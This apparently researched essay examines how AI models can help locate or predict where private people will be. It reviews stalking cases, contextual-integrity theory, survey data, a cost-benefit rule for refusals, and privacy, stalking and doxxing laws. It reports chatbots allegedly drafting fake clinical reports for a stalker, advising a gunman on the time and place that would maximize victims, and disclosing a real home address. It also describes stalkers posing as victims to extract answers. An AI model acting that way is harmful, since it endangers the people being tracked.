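Dadig could locate the women he met without a model. FBI agent Nestoryak (2025) says in *Affidavit in Support of a Criminal Complaint* that Dadig met many of his victims at fitness studios and gyms in Pittsburgh. He met one woman at an event in June 2025 and appeared at the Pilates studio where she worked the following Monday. After a court ordered him to stay away, he went back to the studio, and the staff locked him out and called the police. The woman eventually moved out of her home. If ChatGPT made a difference, it was probably by encouraging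 him, but even that is hard to judge because he had already been harassing women at gyms in 2024 and the quotations come from his own accounts of the conversations.

In a civil lawsuit filed in California in April 2026, a woman accuses OpenAI of helping her former boyfriend stalk and humiliate her. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) says that he allegedly used GPT-4o to write false clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends, colleagues and clients. The allegations it describes are about these reports and his delusions, although an IBTimes UK headline, *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her*, suggests that ChatGPT located her.

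This lawsuit is almost the reverse of the Zhou case. The woman says that OpenAI restored the man's account despite clear warning signs. A judge later ordered the company to keep the account suspended until at least May 6, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). No court had ruled on her allegations when the judge issued the order.

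A chatbot can also pass on a location that the stalker already knows. In a Massachusetts case, prosecutors accused a man of harassing a professor for seven years and of building a chatbot that posed as her on a sex website. 404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform* quotes court records as saying that if a user asked where she lived, the chatbot could give her real home address and invite him over. Strangers could therefore get her address at any time and think she wanted them to come. The man also posted her address and job details on a forum, and the article reports that users there went on to harass her directly.

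In other prosecutions, the use of AI had nothing to do with location. The Justice Department's *New York Man Faces Federal Cyberstalking Charge After Posting AI-Generated Nude Images* (2026) describes a man accused of using fake images to humiliate a student. In Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn*, the accused allegedly used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to make more than 200 sexual videos of a woman he already knew well and regularly exercised with. Counting every stalking case that mentions AI would therefore greatly exaggerate how often AI has helped someone find a victim.

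A lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University involves something closer to prediction, though of a crowd rather than a specific person. *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to state authorities, ChatGPT gave the gunman information about the time and place on campus that would maximize the number of victims. Forecasting where a crowd will be requires no information about any individual, so a safeguard that looks for names or home addresses would not detect it.

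### How much the record leaves out

These cases show that location knowledge can lead to an attack. Youens bought an address and killed someone there, and the singer's attacker started from a selfie. Models can now find people in some of the same ways, so it would be unreasonable to wait for a murder trial involving a chatbot before taking the danger seriously. But the cases can't show how common such attacks are, or how many would not have happened without AI.

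Washington Post journalists searched public records and local news for chatbot logs and found only 12 court cases in two years that cited them, according to Waldvogel and De Vynck's *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*. The cases covered all kinds of disputes, not only stalking. According to the Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*, the logs in many of these cases came from a search of someone's device, and in a handful an AI company had reported a user.

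Twelve is a poor guide to the real number, since police and the parties to civil cases don't have to present all the evidence they collect. Most stalking never reaches the police, and a victim usually has no way to learn how her stalker found her. If he asked a chatbot, she might assume he had followed her or spoken to a friend. Officers who already have threatening texts and a witness may see no need to search his chat history.

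But a stalking case is more likely to make the national news if ChatGPT is involved, and a company's report can lead to a prosecution that would not otherwise have happened, as was perhaps the case with Zhou. The public cases are therefore a poor sample, and it's hard to say which way they are biased overall.

Even a complete chat log would not show whether an attacker needed AI to find the victim. Suppose a man asks a model for a woman's address, gets it and goes to her house. If a website also sold the address for $0.95, he might have found it there an hour later. If he had already tried for months and given up, the model's answer would matter far more. To tell these cases apart, investigators would need his earlier searches as well as the chat. The Grok case shows that they can obtain a user's prompts with a warrant, so such evidence could exist, but nobody seems to be collecting it systematically.

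### Former partners and strangers

In the cases without AI, the attackers were mostly strangers or distant acquaintances, who first had to find an address. They are unusual, since most stalkers know their victims. Police in one of the August 2026 cases said that most stalking follows a bad breakup.

Partners also seem to be more dangerous on average than other stalkers. Mohandie, Meloy and colleagues (2006), in *The RECON Typology of Stalking*, classified 1,005 stalkers in North America. Of those who stalked a current or former partner, 74% had been violent, compared with 36% of those who stalked a stranger who was not a public figure and 2% of those who stalked a public figure. The researchers took their cases from police, prosecutors, a corporate security department and their own files, so the percentages don't describe stalkers in general, but the gap between partners and strangers is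 large.

*A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018) draws on conversations with 39 survivors of partner abuse and 50 professionals who work with such cases. Many of the attacks it describes took little technical skill. An abuser might log in to an account whose password he knew, use the victim's phone, or install a ready-made spying app. Someone who can already see his partner's calendar or her phone's location doesn't need a model to infer her schedule or whereabouts from her posts.

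AI would probably help a former partner most after he has lost that access. Suppose Nora leaves her boyfriend, changes her passwords, moves across the city and joins a new running club. He no longer knows her address or her Tuesday routine, but he still knows her face, her friends, her job and that she runs, which gives him far more to start from than a stranger would have. One new photo or one page of race results might be enough to find her, and a model could check for them every week. No documented case follows this pattern yet, but many victims change their routines to get away from a stalker.

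A safeguard that only withholds home addresses would therefore do more against strangers than against former partners. Zhou's plan involved a gym, and he did not need to ask for an address. A former partner can also make a request sound innocent more easily than a stranger who knows only a name and a profile photo, because the former partner knows the personal details that a worried husband or an old friend would know.

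Victims sometimes need to know where their stalkers are. Nestoryak says that Dadig's victims constantly checked his accounts to find out where he was and what state of mind he was in. If one of those women gave a model his latest photo and asked whether he was back in Pittsburgh, her request could look exactly like a stalker's.

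## Should a model answer? The arguments on each side

A victim's request can look exactly like a stalker's, so a developer has to choose one response for everyone who might send the same words. Answering most questions about where someone took a photo is easy to justify, but the case for refusing is much stronger when the requester wants to know where a private person lives or will be.

### The case for answering

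The information is already public. Nora chose to post photos from her balcony, and her club chose to publish its results. A model doesn't break into anything by reading both pages, and few people would object if a requester read them himself.

If a model refuses, a determined stalker could still find the same information by studying posts online, while everyone else loses a useful answer. Most people who ask presumably mean no harm, though nobody has published a count. They want to know, for example, where a holiday photo was taken or whether an old friend still lives in town.

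Some people ask for much better reasons than curiosity. In 2018, BBC journalists worked out where in northern Cameroon soldiers had killed a group of women and children, partly by identifying a mountain ridge in a video of the killing. Families search for missing relatives. CSPRA's *Finding the Right Balance* (2026), by a coalition that campaigns for access to public records, lists everyday activities that depend on those records, including buying a home, choosing a care provider, enforcing the law and preventing fraud. The coalition has a stake in that access, and most of these activities require checking someone's record rather than predicting their movements.

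People also need to know what their own posts reveal. Chen and colleagues intended IcebergExplorer partly to show people what is exposed, where it came from and how serious it is. If models refused to draw such conclusions, Nora might never find out that the church tower identifies her street, while a stalker with a less cautious tool still could.

Another argument for answering is fairness. Police forces can buy programs like GeoSpy, and anyone with money can hire an investigator. If general-purpose models refuse, institutions and people who can pay will still be able to locate others, while a local reporter investigating those institutions will lack the same ability.

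These arguments strongly support image geolocation in general, but the case they make for tracking a named private person is much weaker. The BBC's journalists needed to know where an event had happened, and predicting a private person's location would not have helped them.

### How public facts add up to a private one

*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, by the privacy theorist Nissenbaum (2019), retells a story about a priest at a party. The priest mentions that the first person who ever confessed to him admitted to a murder. Later a man greets the priest warmly and tells another guest that he was the first person to confess to the priest. The guest now knows the man is a murderer, although nobody has said so.

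In Nora's case too, someone has to infer that she will probably walk home to an empty flat after the time trial next Tuesday, because nobody published that conclusion.

Nissenbaum argues that being allowed to use raw facts does not entitle a company to use whatever follows from them, though companies often assume it does. Shoppers may accept that a store knows what they bought but still be shocked that it has worked out they are pregnant. In her view, the norms for information about pregnancy still apply even if a company can infer it from purchases of vitamins and toiletries. She adds that there may even be a case for restricting the shopping data because of what it can reveal.

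A US appeals court reasoned similarly in a 2010 ruling on GPS tracking. It held that prolonged surveillance reveals things no single trip does, such as "what a person does repeatedly, what he does not do" (quoted in Martin and Nissenbaum, 2020, *What Is It About Location?*).

Combining facts about people isn't wrong in itself. Biographers do it, and so do friends planning a surprise party. The more defensible claim is that the combined fact needs its own justification, even if each fact behind it was harmless. The friends have a justification, but a stranger who asks where Nora will be on Tuesday hasn't offered one.

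The argument that a determined person could find the information anyway doesn't apply to the many people who aren't determined. Someone furious at two in the morning may give up after an hour of fruitless searching. Martin and Nissenbaum cite two legal scholars, Hartzog and Stutzman, who identify four things that make online information less obscure: search engines can find it, no password protects it, it identifies the person, and it is easy to understand. An agent such as IcebergExplorer can make up for a lack of three of these by finding the page, connecting it to a name and explaining what it means, which often leaves a password as the only obstacle.

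The target also has no say. Nora never learns that someone asked about her, so she can't object or correct a mistake. She also can't easily remove the evidence, since organizations that publish names usually want to keep their pages up. Mireshghallah and Li describe how users of Weibo, a Chinese social network, discovered in April 2025 that entering a user's ID into its AI search could bring up personal details. Many were alarmed, and they had found out only by trying the search.

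Finally, answering a request that should be refused can do more harm than refusing needlessly. Someone who isn't told where a holiday photo comes from can ask elsewhere, but once a stalker has an address, nobody can take it back, and the target may have to move. This is a reason to refuse in doubtful cases, though a weaker one when refusing could also lead to a death, as in the search for a missing child.

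### Contextual integrity

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) explains why using public information can still breach privacy. Contextual integrity holds that information carries the norms of the setting in which people shared it, and that a flow of information breaches privacy when it goes against those norms. The theory doesn't require secrecy, so tenants can tell a landlord what they earn without a breach of privacy, because that is normal when renting a home.

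Judging a flow requires specifying five parameters: who the information is about (the subject), who passes it on (the sender), who gets it (the recipient), what kind of information it is, and the conditions under which it moves (the transmission principle). The table compares the club's publication of its results with a model's answer to a stranger who asks where Nora will be on Tuesday.

| Parameter | The club publishes its results | A model answers the stranger |
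|---|---|---|
| Subject | Nora, as a runner | Nora, as someone a stranger wants to find |
| Sender | Her running club | An AI model |
| Recipient | Runners and others who follow the club | A person whose identity and purpose nobody has checked |
| Information type | Her time in a finished race | Where she will be next week, and whether she will go home alone |
| Transmission principle | The club posts results openly, and runners know this | The model replies in private, and Nora never finds out |

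The subject is still Nora, but almost everything else has changed. That makes the new flow suspect but not necessarily wrong, since some new flows do a lot of good. Nissenbaum therefore adds a second stage that weighs the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the original setting.

Nora's interest in her safety clearly outweighs a stranger's unexplained interest in where she will be that evening. The purpose of the setting also matters. Nissenbaum points out that patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away. Runners who thought strangers were using the results to find them might likewise race under false names or leave the club. By contrast, if a new member asks a model when the time trial starts, answering fits the norms, because the club published the time for new members.

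Diamantis argues in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that the theory leaves too much room for choice, because its first stage often means comparing a new technology with an older one. Scholars once compared search engines to public libraries, for example. If a chatbot is like a librarian, it should answer a question without asking why, but if it is more like a private investigator, it should find out what the client wants the information for. Diamantis fears that well-funded companies would win such arguments in court. An AI company that writes its own refusal policy can choose the comparison it prefers even more easily, because no opponent is there to suggest a different one.

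Diamantis also mentions other critics' concern that general norms can overlook vulnerable people. Most of Nora's clubmates may be happy with open results, but a runner who has moved across the country to escape her former husband would not be.

The theory is hard to turn into instructions for a model. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (2026) includes one attempt, a written policy for questions about where a photo was taken. It tells the model to name no place if the photo shows a private setting or a child, to name only the city in moderately sensitive cases, and to give an exact location only if a public place is clearly the intended subject. The policy accounts fairly well for the kind of information but not for who receives it, because the model is given only a photo and a question. Under this policy, the model should refuse to tell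 a man where a picture of his grandmother in her kitchen was taken, but it might give someone the exact location of a stranger's selfie at a landmark ten minutes after she posted it.

### What people find acceptable

A theory built on norms needs evidence about what people accept. Martin and Nissenbaum analyzed the answers of about 1,400 American adults, who each rated 30 short scenarios from −100 (definitely not OK) to +100 (definitely OK). In each scenario, someone obtained location data and used it to work out whether a person had been at a particular place.

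The average rating was negative in all three versions of the survey, and it depended most on who received the data. Ratings averaged about −47 for a commercial service such as Yelp and almost exactly zero for the FBI. The FBI's average fell to −36 in a version that also described how long the tracking lasted and what the data revealed, such as whether someone had a chronic illness. Family members had the highest average in that version, roughly −28. This makes it harder to base refusals on public opinion, since many stalkers are current or former partners.

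The source of the data mattered far less. On this 200-point scale, respondents rated taking it from geotagged social media posts at most about ten points more acceptable than taking it from phones, cameras or fitness apps. They evidently did not think that posting something entitles others to use it.

In a follow-up with about 300 people, scenarios in which someone acquired location data from social media posts received an average rating of +17. When the scenario added that the recipient used the data to work out whether a person had been at a place such as a liquor store, the average dropped to −4. Martin and Nissenbaum attribute the drop to naming the place. But the longer scenario also gave the recipient a purpose, so people may have been reacting to someone checking up on a person.

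Smaller studies suggest something similar. The 60 people Chen and colleagues surveyed rated a profile compiled from many sources as more invasive than the single facts in it. But they disagreed about whether looking into public information invades privacy at all, and their answers ranged from "not an invasion" to "severe invasion". They seem to have objected more to the compiled profile than to the search for information.

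In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026), 18 regular ChatGPT users looked at 215 conclusions that a model had drawn about them from their own chats. They were more curious than upset, but much less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps using the conclusions than with the chatbot's provider using them. This is weak evidence about Nora, who never chose to use the model.

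Skeptics reply that people claim to value privacy and then share their data freely, a pattern that Grainge and colleagues call the privacy paradox. Martin and Nissenbaum consider the label a mistake, because people often don't know what happens to their data after they share it. That seems right here, since someone who posts a photo for friends has not agreed to let a stranger use it to find her house. None of these surveys asked whether a chatbot should tell a stranger where someone will be, so we can only extrapolate that most respondents would probably say no.

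### Whether a forecast is worse than a past location

UCGIS, a consortium of universities that study geographic information, notes that people may worry more about others knowing their current or future locations than their past ones. This makes sense for physical safety, since an attacker can only reach a person where they are or will be.

But revealing where someone has been can itself do harm. In Martin and Nissenbaum's surveys, respondents rated inferences about whether someone had voted or attended a rally as the least acceptable, at about −50. Many forecasts are harmless, such as when a band will play in Leeds.

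It is also easy to predict where someone will be from where they have been. A model that refuses to predict where Nora will be on Tuesday but lists her last eleven race results has given the requester nearly the same information. A home address also lets someone predict where she will be, because people go home at night. A rule against predictions therefore won't work unless it also covers addresses and repeated past locations.

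A forecast does differ, because Nora can still prove it wrong by staying at home. But that protects her only if she knows about the forecast, and even then she has to give up her evening.

Forecasts can also be wrong when the target has done nothing to mislead the model, and these errors endanger other people. Suppose a model gives the right home address nine times out of ten. When it gives the wrong one, an honest requester might have a letter returned, but a violent requester could go to a stranger's home. He will probably realize his mistake at once if he is looking for a former partner, but he may not if he knows the target only from an argument online, and the stranger has no reason to be on guard.

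Better accuracy doesn't solve this problem, because it protects strangers but puts the target at greater risk. Admitting uncertainty doesn't solve it either. It might make a careful requester check before acting, but it would also tell a stalker which address to try next.

### A simple decision rule

Some of these arguments fit into a simple rule. Take all requests of one kind. Let $m$ be the share that come from malicious requesters, and $u$ the share of those who would fail without the model. An answer gives each honest requester an average benefit $b$. Each malicious requester who would otherwise have failed causes an average harm $h$. Answering does more good than harm if

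$$(1-m)\,b > m\,u\,h$$

Suppose that 1% of requesters are malicious and that 20% of those would fail without the model. Out of 10,000 requests, 9,900 are honest and 100 are malicious. Eighty of the malicious requesters would get the information elsewhere, so answering enables 20 harms that would not otherwise happen. If $h$ is the average size of each harm and $b$ is the average benefit of answering an honest request, refusing is right when $20h$ is more than $9{,}900b$, or when $h$ is more than 495 times $b$.

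An attack is surely more than 495 times as bad as a little unsatisfied curiosity. But $h$ is an average, and many malicious requesters would never act on the answer. If one in a hundred of the malicious requesters who depend on the model would attack someone, and the rest would do nothing, the attack has to be 49,500 times as bad as the benefit is good. If the benefit is ten minutes saved, that is about 344 days of people's time. A killing is clearly worse than losing that much time, but a single unwanted visit probably isn't.

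The table shows how many times larger than $b$ the harm must be before refusing is right.

| Malicious share ($m$) | 5% would otherwise fail | 20% would otherwise fail | 50% would otherwise fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19,980 | 4,995 | 1,998 |
| 1% | 1,980 | 495 | 198 |
| 10% | 180 | 45 | 18 |

Nobody has measured $m$ or $u$, so these numbers illustrate the rule and don't estimate the real threshold. Still, $m$ must depend heavily on the request. It is presumably tiny for a photo of a famous bridge and much higher for a question about when a named woman will be home alone, so the same rule can support answering the first and refusing the second.

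The rule also exposes a gap in the argument that the information is available anyway. If stalkers can find it elsewhere, so can many honest requesters, who then lose little when a model refuses. Let $B$ be the full value of the information to an honest requester, and suppose that honest and malicious requesters would fail equally often without the model. Then, leaving aside any time saved, $b = uB$, and $u$ cancels out:

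$$(1-m)\,B > m\,h$$

If $m$ is 1%, refusing is right when $h$ is more than 99 times $B$, however easy the information is to find. The argument that people can easily find the information anyway becomes somewhat stronger if stalkers search harder than honest people do, because a refusal then mostly stops honest people.

The rule adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. Requesters get the benefits, while the targets, more of whom are women than men, bear the risk. Someone who believes that Nora has a right not to be hunted would say that exposing her is wrong no matter how many other people benefit. A less absolute view gives her safety extra weight but lets a large enough benefit override it. Rights can also favor answering, since people have a right to seek information and report on the powerful.

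The rule also treats $m$ as fixed. One stalker might rephrase the same request fifty times, and a model known to answer would attract more stalkers.

### Hard cases

A model should repeat the time and place of a politician's public meeting, because her office publishes them so that people will turn up. That reason doesn't apply to her route home or her gym. Reporters who want to hold her to account mostly need to know where she was, for example whether she missed a vote to attend a donor's party. They can ask afterwards, when the answer is far less useful to an attacker. Protesters who want to gather outside her house are a harder case, because they need the same information as an assassin. Refusing them seems justified, since they can protest at her office.

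A process server delivers court papers, often to people who don't want them. The job is lawful and sometimes protects victims, because a court may need to notify a stalker before it can issue a lasting order against him. But anyone can claim to be a process server. A specialized service could check the claim and keep a record of each search, which an ordinary chatbot doesn't do. Courts can also allow other ways of delivering papers when nobody can find the person. A general-purpose model should probably explain those options and leave the search to a service that verifies its clients.

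When a parent writes that their teenager has been missing since last night, the child's life might be at stake. Even if 10% of such requests were malicious and half of the malicious requesters would fail without the model's help, refusing would be justified only if the harm from helping one of them were at least 18 times the benefit of helping a genuine parent. That seems to be enough reason to answer the parent.

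However, $b$ includes only what the model adds to what the police can do, and the police can often get phone records. They can also find out whether the teenager ran away from violence at home, and check on the teenager without telling the parent where they are. A violent parent would send the same message as a frightened one. The best default is for the model to tell the parent to call the police immediately, and to help them gather a description, a list of friends and any recent messages for the police. A developer who chooses this default has to accept that a teenager could die if the police are slow to act.

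A stalking victim who asks where her stalker will be has perhaps the strongest case for getting an answer. It could keep her safe, and her stalker has forfeited much of his claim to be left alone. But stalkers sometimes present themselves as victims, and if a model makes an exception for victims, stalkers will know what to say to get an answer.

A model can still do a lot for her without predicting his movements. It can help her work out which of her habits he knows, record what he has done, and contact an advocate or the police. Even a narrower question, such as whether his latest photo shows her neighborhood, is risky to answer. A yes could give her time to leave, but a stalker who claimed to be the victim could ask the same question about her photo, trying one neighborhood after another until he got a yes.

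## What the law, platforms and AI developers forbid

Very few written rules mention predicting where a person will be. Most relevant laws regulate what companies do with location data, or punish people for spreading an address to frighten someone or for stalking that has already begun. The clearest exception is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which explicitly mentions predictions of a person's movements. AI companies' policies on strangers' private information are often stricter than the law, but they rarely mention predictions either.

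### Data protection in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. Article 4 lists location data among the things that can identify a person. It also defines profiling as the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics, including predicting their "location or movements". So if a model infers Nora's address from her balcony, or predicts that she will be at the track on Tuesday, the result is personal data even though she never published it. Under long-standing guidance from European regulators, incorrect inferences about a person are also personal data.

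The GDPR covers a movement record without a name only if someone could identify the person. Under the regulation's preamble, this includes identification by any means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. In a 2016 case about the IP addresses of website visitors, the EU's Court of Justice added that a means doesn't count if it is illegal or takes a disproportionate amount of time, money and labor.

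Whether a record counts as personal data can therefore change while the law stays the same. Krumm could name so few of his drivers that a company then had some basis for calling such records anonymous. The agent that Thees and colleagues built named far more people for a couple of dollars per attempt, a cost that is hard to call disproportionate. As agents improve, more of the nameless records that brokers sell should count as personal data.

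EU law gives extra protection to data that indirectly reveals sensitive facts, such as a person's sexual orientation. The EU's Court of Justice held this in 2022, in a case about a Lithuanian law that required officials to declare their partners' names, which the authorities then published online. By the same reasoning, a forecast that someone will be at a particular mosque on Friday could count as sensitive data about their religion.

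None of this makes a forecast illegal in itself. A company needs a legal basis for handling personal data, and without the target's consent an AI company would probably have to rely on "legitimate interests". It would have to show that the answer serves a real interest, its own or the requester's, and that the target's interests don't outweigh it, a test that resembles the second stage of Nissenbaum's theory. The company could easily justify telling a man where his grandmother stood in 1962, but it probably couldn't justify telling a stranger who gives no reason where Nora will be on Tuesday evening.

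The company must normally also tell people when it gets their data from a source other than them, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. AI companies presumably rely on this exception whenever a chatbot looks someone up.

The GDPR may not apply to the requester, because it exempts individuals who act for purely personal or household purposes. Nora's former boyfriend could argue that this covers a private chat, but the Court of Justice reads the exemption narrowly. In 2014 it refused to exempt a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street. Even if the boyfriend were exempt, companies that provide the means for such personal use must still comply, according to the regulation's preamble. The AI company would then carry most of the legal responsibility for the answer.

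### California's definition of precise geolocation

California's privacy law treats "precise geolocation" as sensitive information, so people can tell a business to limit how it uses theirs. The law defines it as data that locates a person within an area no larger than a circle with a radius of 1,850 feet (564 meters), which is almost exactly one square kilometer. DoxBench uses the same radius as its threshold.

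For someone in Nora's position, the source of the data matters more than the size of the circle. The definition covers only data derived from a device, and its drafters evidently had phones' location readings in mind. A model that recognizes a church tower in a photo uses no such reading, though a lawyer could argue that a photo from a phone is also data derived from a device. The law also excludes most information that people have lawfully made public. An answer on DoxBench can therefore be accurate to within 564 meters and still not count as precise geolocation under the law.

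Virginia's law uses a slightly smaller radius, 1,750 feet, and refers to information derived from "technology". That wording fits a model's inference better, but Virginia also excludes publicly available information.

A different part of California's law is stricter about inferences, and treats those a business draws to build a profile of someone as personal information. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that this holds even if the business drew them from public sources. A Californian could therefore ask a large company for the routine it had inferred about her. This right is of little use against a chatbot that works out her routine for one stranger and keeps no profile under her name. The law doesn't apply to the stranger, because he isn't a business.

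### Stalking and doxxing offences

Criminal law does apply to individuals. The US federal stalking law covers someone who intends to kill, injure, harass or intimidate a person, or who puts them under surveillance for one of those purposes. It requires at least two acts that put the victim in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or that cause or are likely to cause substantial emotional distress. The law in England and Wales includes following someone, spying on them and monitoring their internet use among its examples of stalking.

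These laws apply equally whether the stalker learned where to wait from a chatbot, a friend or his own memory. A forecast could be part of the crime, and the chat log could help prove what he intended. But stalking laws mostly take effect after the stalker has acted on the forecast, because one question to a chatbot is not a course of conduct and a target who never hears about it has nothing to report.

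Laws on tracking devices apply earlier, but only to physical devices. California makes it a crime to use an electronic tracker to determine a person's location or movements, and defines a tracker as something attached to a vehicle or another movable thing. A man commits this offence as soon as he hides a tracker in his former girlfriend's car, but not if he gets much the same information by having a model read her posts.

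Doxxing laws are newer. The Dutch offence, in force since January 1, 2024, covers anyone who obtains, spreads or otherwise makes available another person's identifying data in order to frighten them, cause them serious nuisance or seriously hinder them in their work. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, with higher penalties when the victim is, for example, a politician, judge, journalist or police officer.

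Because the Dutch law covers obtaining data, it could apply to a requester who never tells anyone what he learned. A man who got a woman's address from a chatbot in order to terrify her would seem to have committed the offence before he went there. Prosecutors would still have to prove his purpose, which is hard unless he wrote it down, as Zhou did. It is also unclear whether a forecast counts as identifying data. An address clearly does, but "she will be at the track at seven" may not, because the requester already knows who she is.

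Australia's offence, created in December 2024, covers data that allows others to identify, contact or locate a person, and a forecast of where someone will be fits that description well. But the offender has to publish or distribute the data online or by phone, in a way that a reasonable person would regard as menacing or harassing. The maximum sentence is six years in prison, or seven if the offender targets people because of a characteristic such as race or religion. Someone who posted Nora's Tuesday routine with an invitation to go and scare her could face prosecution, but the offence would not cover someone who asked a model for the routine and kept the answer to himself.

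### Laws that protect addresses

New Jersey passed Daniel's Law in 2020, after the attack on Judge Salas's family, and named it after her son. Judges, prosecutors, police officers and close relatives who live with them can tell a business in writing to stop disclosing their home address or unlisted phone number. It has ten business days to comply and can owe at least $1,000 for each violation.

The law covers making an address available in any way, so it would seem to apply to an AI company whose model gave out a judge's address after the company received a written notice, even if the model had inferred the address from photos. Complying would be harder for the AI company than for a data broker, which can delete the address from its database, because the model could work out the same address again from a new photo.

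Daniel's Law doesn't cover routines, so a business could reveal which church a judge attends, as Salas's attacker knew, without breaking it.

The Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act, which Congress passed in 2022, is broader in this respect. It protects only federal judges and their families, but the information it covers includes school schedules, some work schedules and the routes people take to school or work. Data brokers may not knowingly sell this information, and other businesses must take it off the internet on request. The law exempts news stories and other speech on matters of public concern. Schedules and routes are most of what a stalker needs to forecast where someone will be, so this law is probably the closest that US law comes to protecting people from such forecasts.

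### Limits on the police

The US Supreme Court has ruled twice on records of where people's phones have been, and both times it sided with the person the police had located. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police conduct a search, in the constitutional sense, when they get records of a suspect's location over a long period from a phone company. At the time, the court had not decided whether getting a few hours of data was also a search, as UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains.

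The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* on June 29, 2026. According to the official summary, the case arose from a robbery at a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019. Witness accounts and camera footage showed the robber apparently talking on a phone, but the police did not have a name. They obtained a geofence warrant, which is used to find out who was at a given place. It required Google to provide data on every phone within 150 meters of the credit union.

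Google first gave the police location records without names for the hour around the robbery. The officers narrowed the list and got two hours of movements, inside and outside the circle, for the people still on it. They then narrowed it again, and Google named three users. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and moved toward a residential area right after it.

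These steps resemble the re-identification experiments by Thees and colleagues, except that Google already had the names. The data was also much more precise than a typical model's guess from a photo. Google's records located a phone to within about 20 meters, an average of 720 times a day. The phone company records in Carpenter averaged 101 locations a day.

The court held, by six votes to three, that getting this data was a search because people reasonably expect their phone's location to stay private. The majority rejected the government's argument that two hours was too short to matter, saying that even brief monitoring can reveal a person's political, religious and sexual associations. It also rejected the argument that Chatrie had given up his privacy by letting Google collect the data. It said people don't share such records in the ordinary sense, because the records are a by-product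 of using a phone.

The ruling does not ban geofence warrants (Macdonald, 2026, *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail*). The Supreme Court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether this particular warrant was reasonable (Wisconsin State Public Defender, 2026, *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy*).

Both decisions rest on the Fourth Amendment, which restricts the government but not private individuals. Nora's former boyfriend could not violate it by asking a chatbot about her, nor would a company violate it by answering him.

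The rulings also don't clearly prevent the police from asking a model to work out a suspect's routine from public posts. The majority's point about sharing might even count against the suspect, since Nora meant other people to see her photos, unlike a location log on Google's servers. But the court's concern about how much a few hours of movements reveal would also apply to a routine assembled from posts.

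### Social media platforms

Platforms have more direct rules about other people's locations, because users were posting them long before chatbots could infer them. The best-known change came in December 2022, when Twitter (now X) announced that it had updated its policy "to prohibit sharing someone else's live location in most cases" (quoted in Dzafri, 2022, *Twitter bans sharing “someone else’s location”, which includes Elon Musk’s flight-tracking account*).

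The change also led to the suspension of @ElonJet, an account that used public flight data to post the movements of Elon Musk's private jet. According to Engadget's *Twitter conveniently reveals a location sharing policy amid Elonjet controversy*, Musk, who owned the company, had promised a month earlier not to ban the account, although he called it a direct risk to his safety. Twitter suspended it, restored it and suspended it again on the same day. Because the new rule restricted information that anyone could have looked up, critics had good reason to suspect that Musk had changed the rules for his own benefit. The principle behind the rule is still sound, and it also supports refusing to combine Nora's public posts.

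The rule has a gap for forecasts. X's *Politika v oblasti súkromných informácií a médií*, a 2024 copy of the policy under a Slovak title, defines a live location as one from the same moment or the same day, so a post saying where Nora will be next Tuesday does not give a live location. The 2022 rule also exempted locations connected with public events, and an open time trial at a running club could well count as a public event.

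X's *Private Content* policy separately forbids posting someone's home address, GPS coordinates or other details of private locations without permission. X acts against people who share this information to harass someone, but it may leave a post up if the user was trying to help in a crisis. A forecast of when Nora will be at home would probably break the policy because it points to a private place, but a forecast of when she will be at the track might not.

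Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used to let users post a private home address if it was already public. Its Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews its content decisions, recommended ending that exception in February 2022, and Meta agreed two months later. The board's reasoning was close to the argument about aggregation. An address does less harm in an obscure public record than in a post that thousands of angry people can see. Meta still planned to allow pictures of the outside of a home if the property was the focus of a news story, but not if users were organizing a protest against the resident.

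These rules apply to posts, which other users can see and report. They do little to restrain a model in a private chat, where only the person asking sees the answer.

### What AI companies tell their users and models

AI companies publish usage policies, which list what customers may not do, and behavior specifications, which describe how the model should respond. A company can close a stalker's account for breaking the usage policy, but that protects the target only if someone notices the stalker. A rule in the behavior specification can keep the model from helping the stalker find the target in the first place.

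OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how its models should behave, and the October 2025 version contains the firmest privacy rule of this kind. It tells models to withhold people's private or sensitive details "even if the information is available somewhere online". The rule has the document's highest level of authority, so a business that builds a people-finding app on OpenAI's models can't switch it off. OpenAI revised the document that December and acknowledges that its models don't yet follow it fully.

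For public figures, the model should give information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. In one example, a user asks for the contact details of Toronto's mayor, and the model should provide her office's number but withhold her personal one. In another, a user asks for the home addresses and phone numbers of everyone at a company, and the model should decline and suggest a better way to approach the business. A model also breaks the document's rules if it refuses to give out the mayor's office number or list local real estate agents.

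All these examples involve contact details that someone has already written down, rather than photos, inferred addresses or weekly routines. A model could reasonably conclude that Nora's address is private, since the specification makes privacy depend partly on context. It is less obvious what the model should do with her race results, none of which is private or sensitive on its own.

Another rule in the specification could make this problem worse by letting models reformat or analyze private material that the user supplies, since the user already has it. In the specification's example, a user uploads an alumni directory and the model turns it into a list of names, class years and phone numbers. Nora's former boyfriend could paste in a season of race results and ask for a table of the evenings she ran. Under this rule the model should probably make the table, and he could then see the pattern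 himself. If he asked where she would be next week, the answer would go beyond what he had pasted, and the rule would probably no longer apply.

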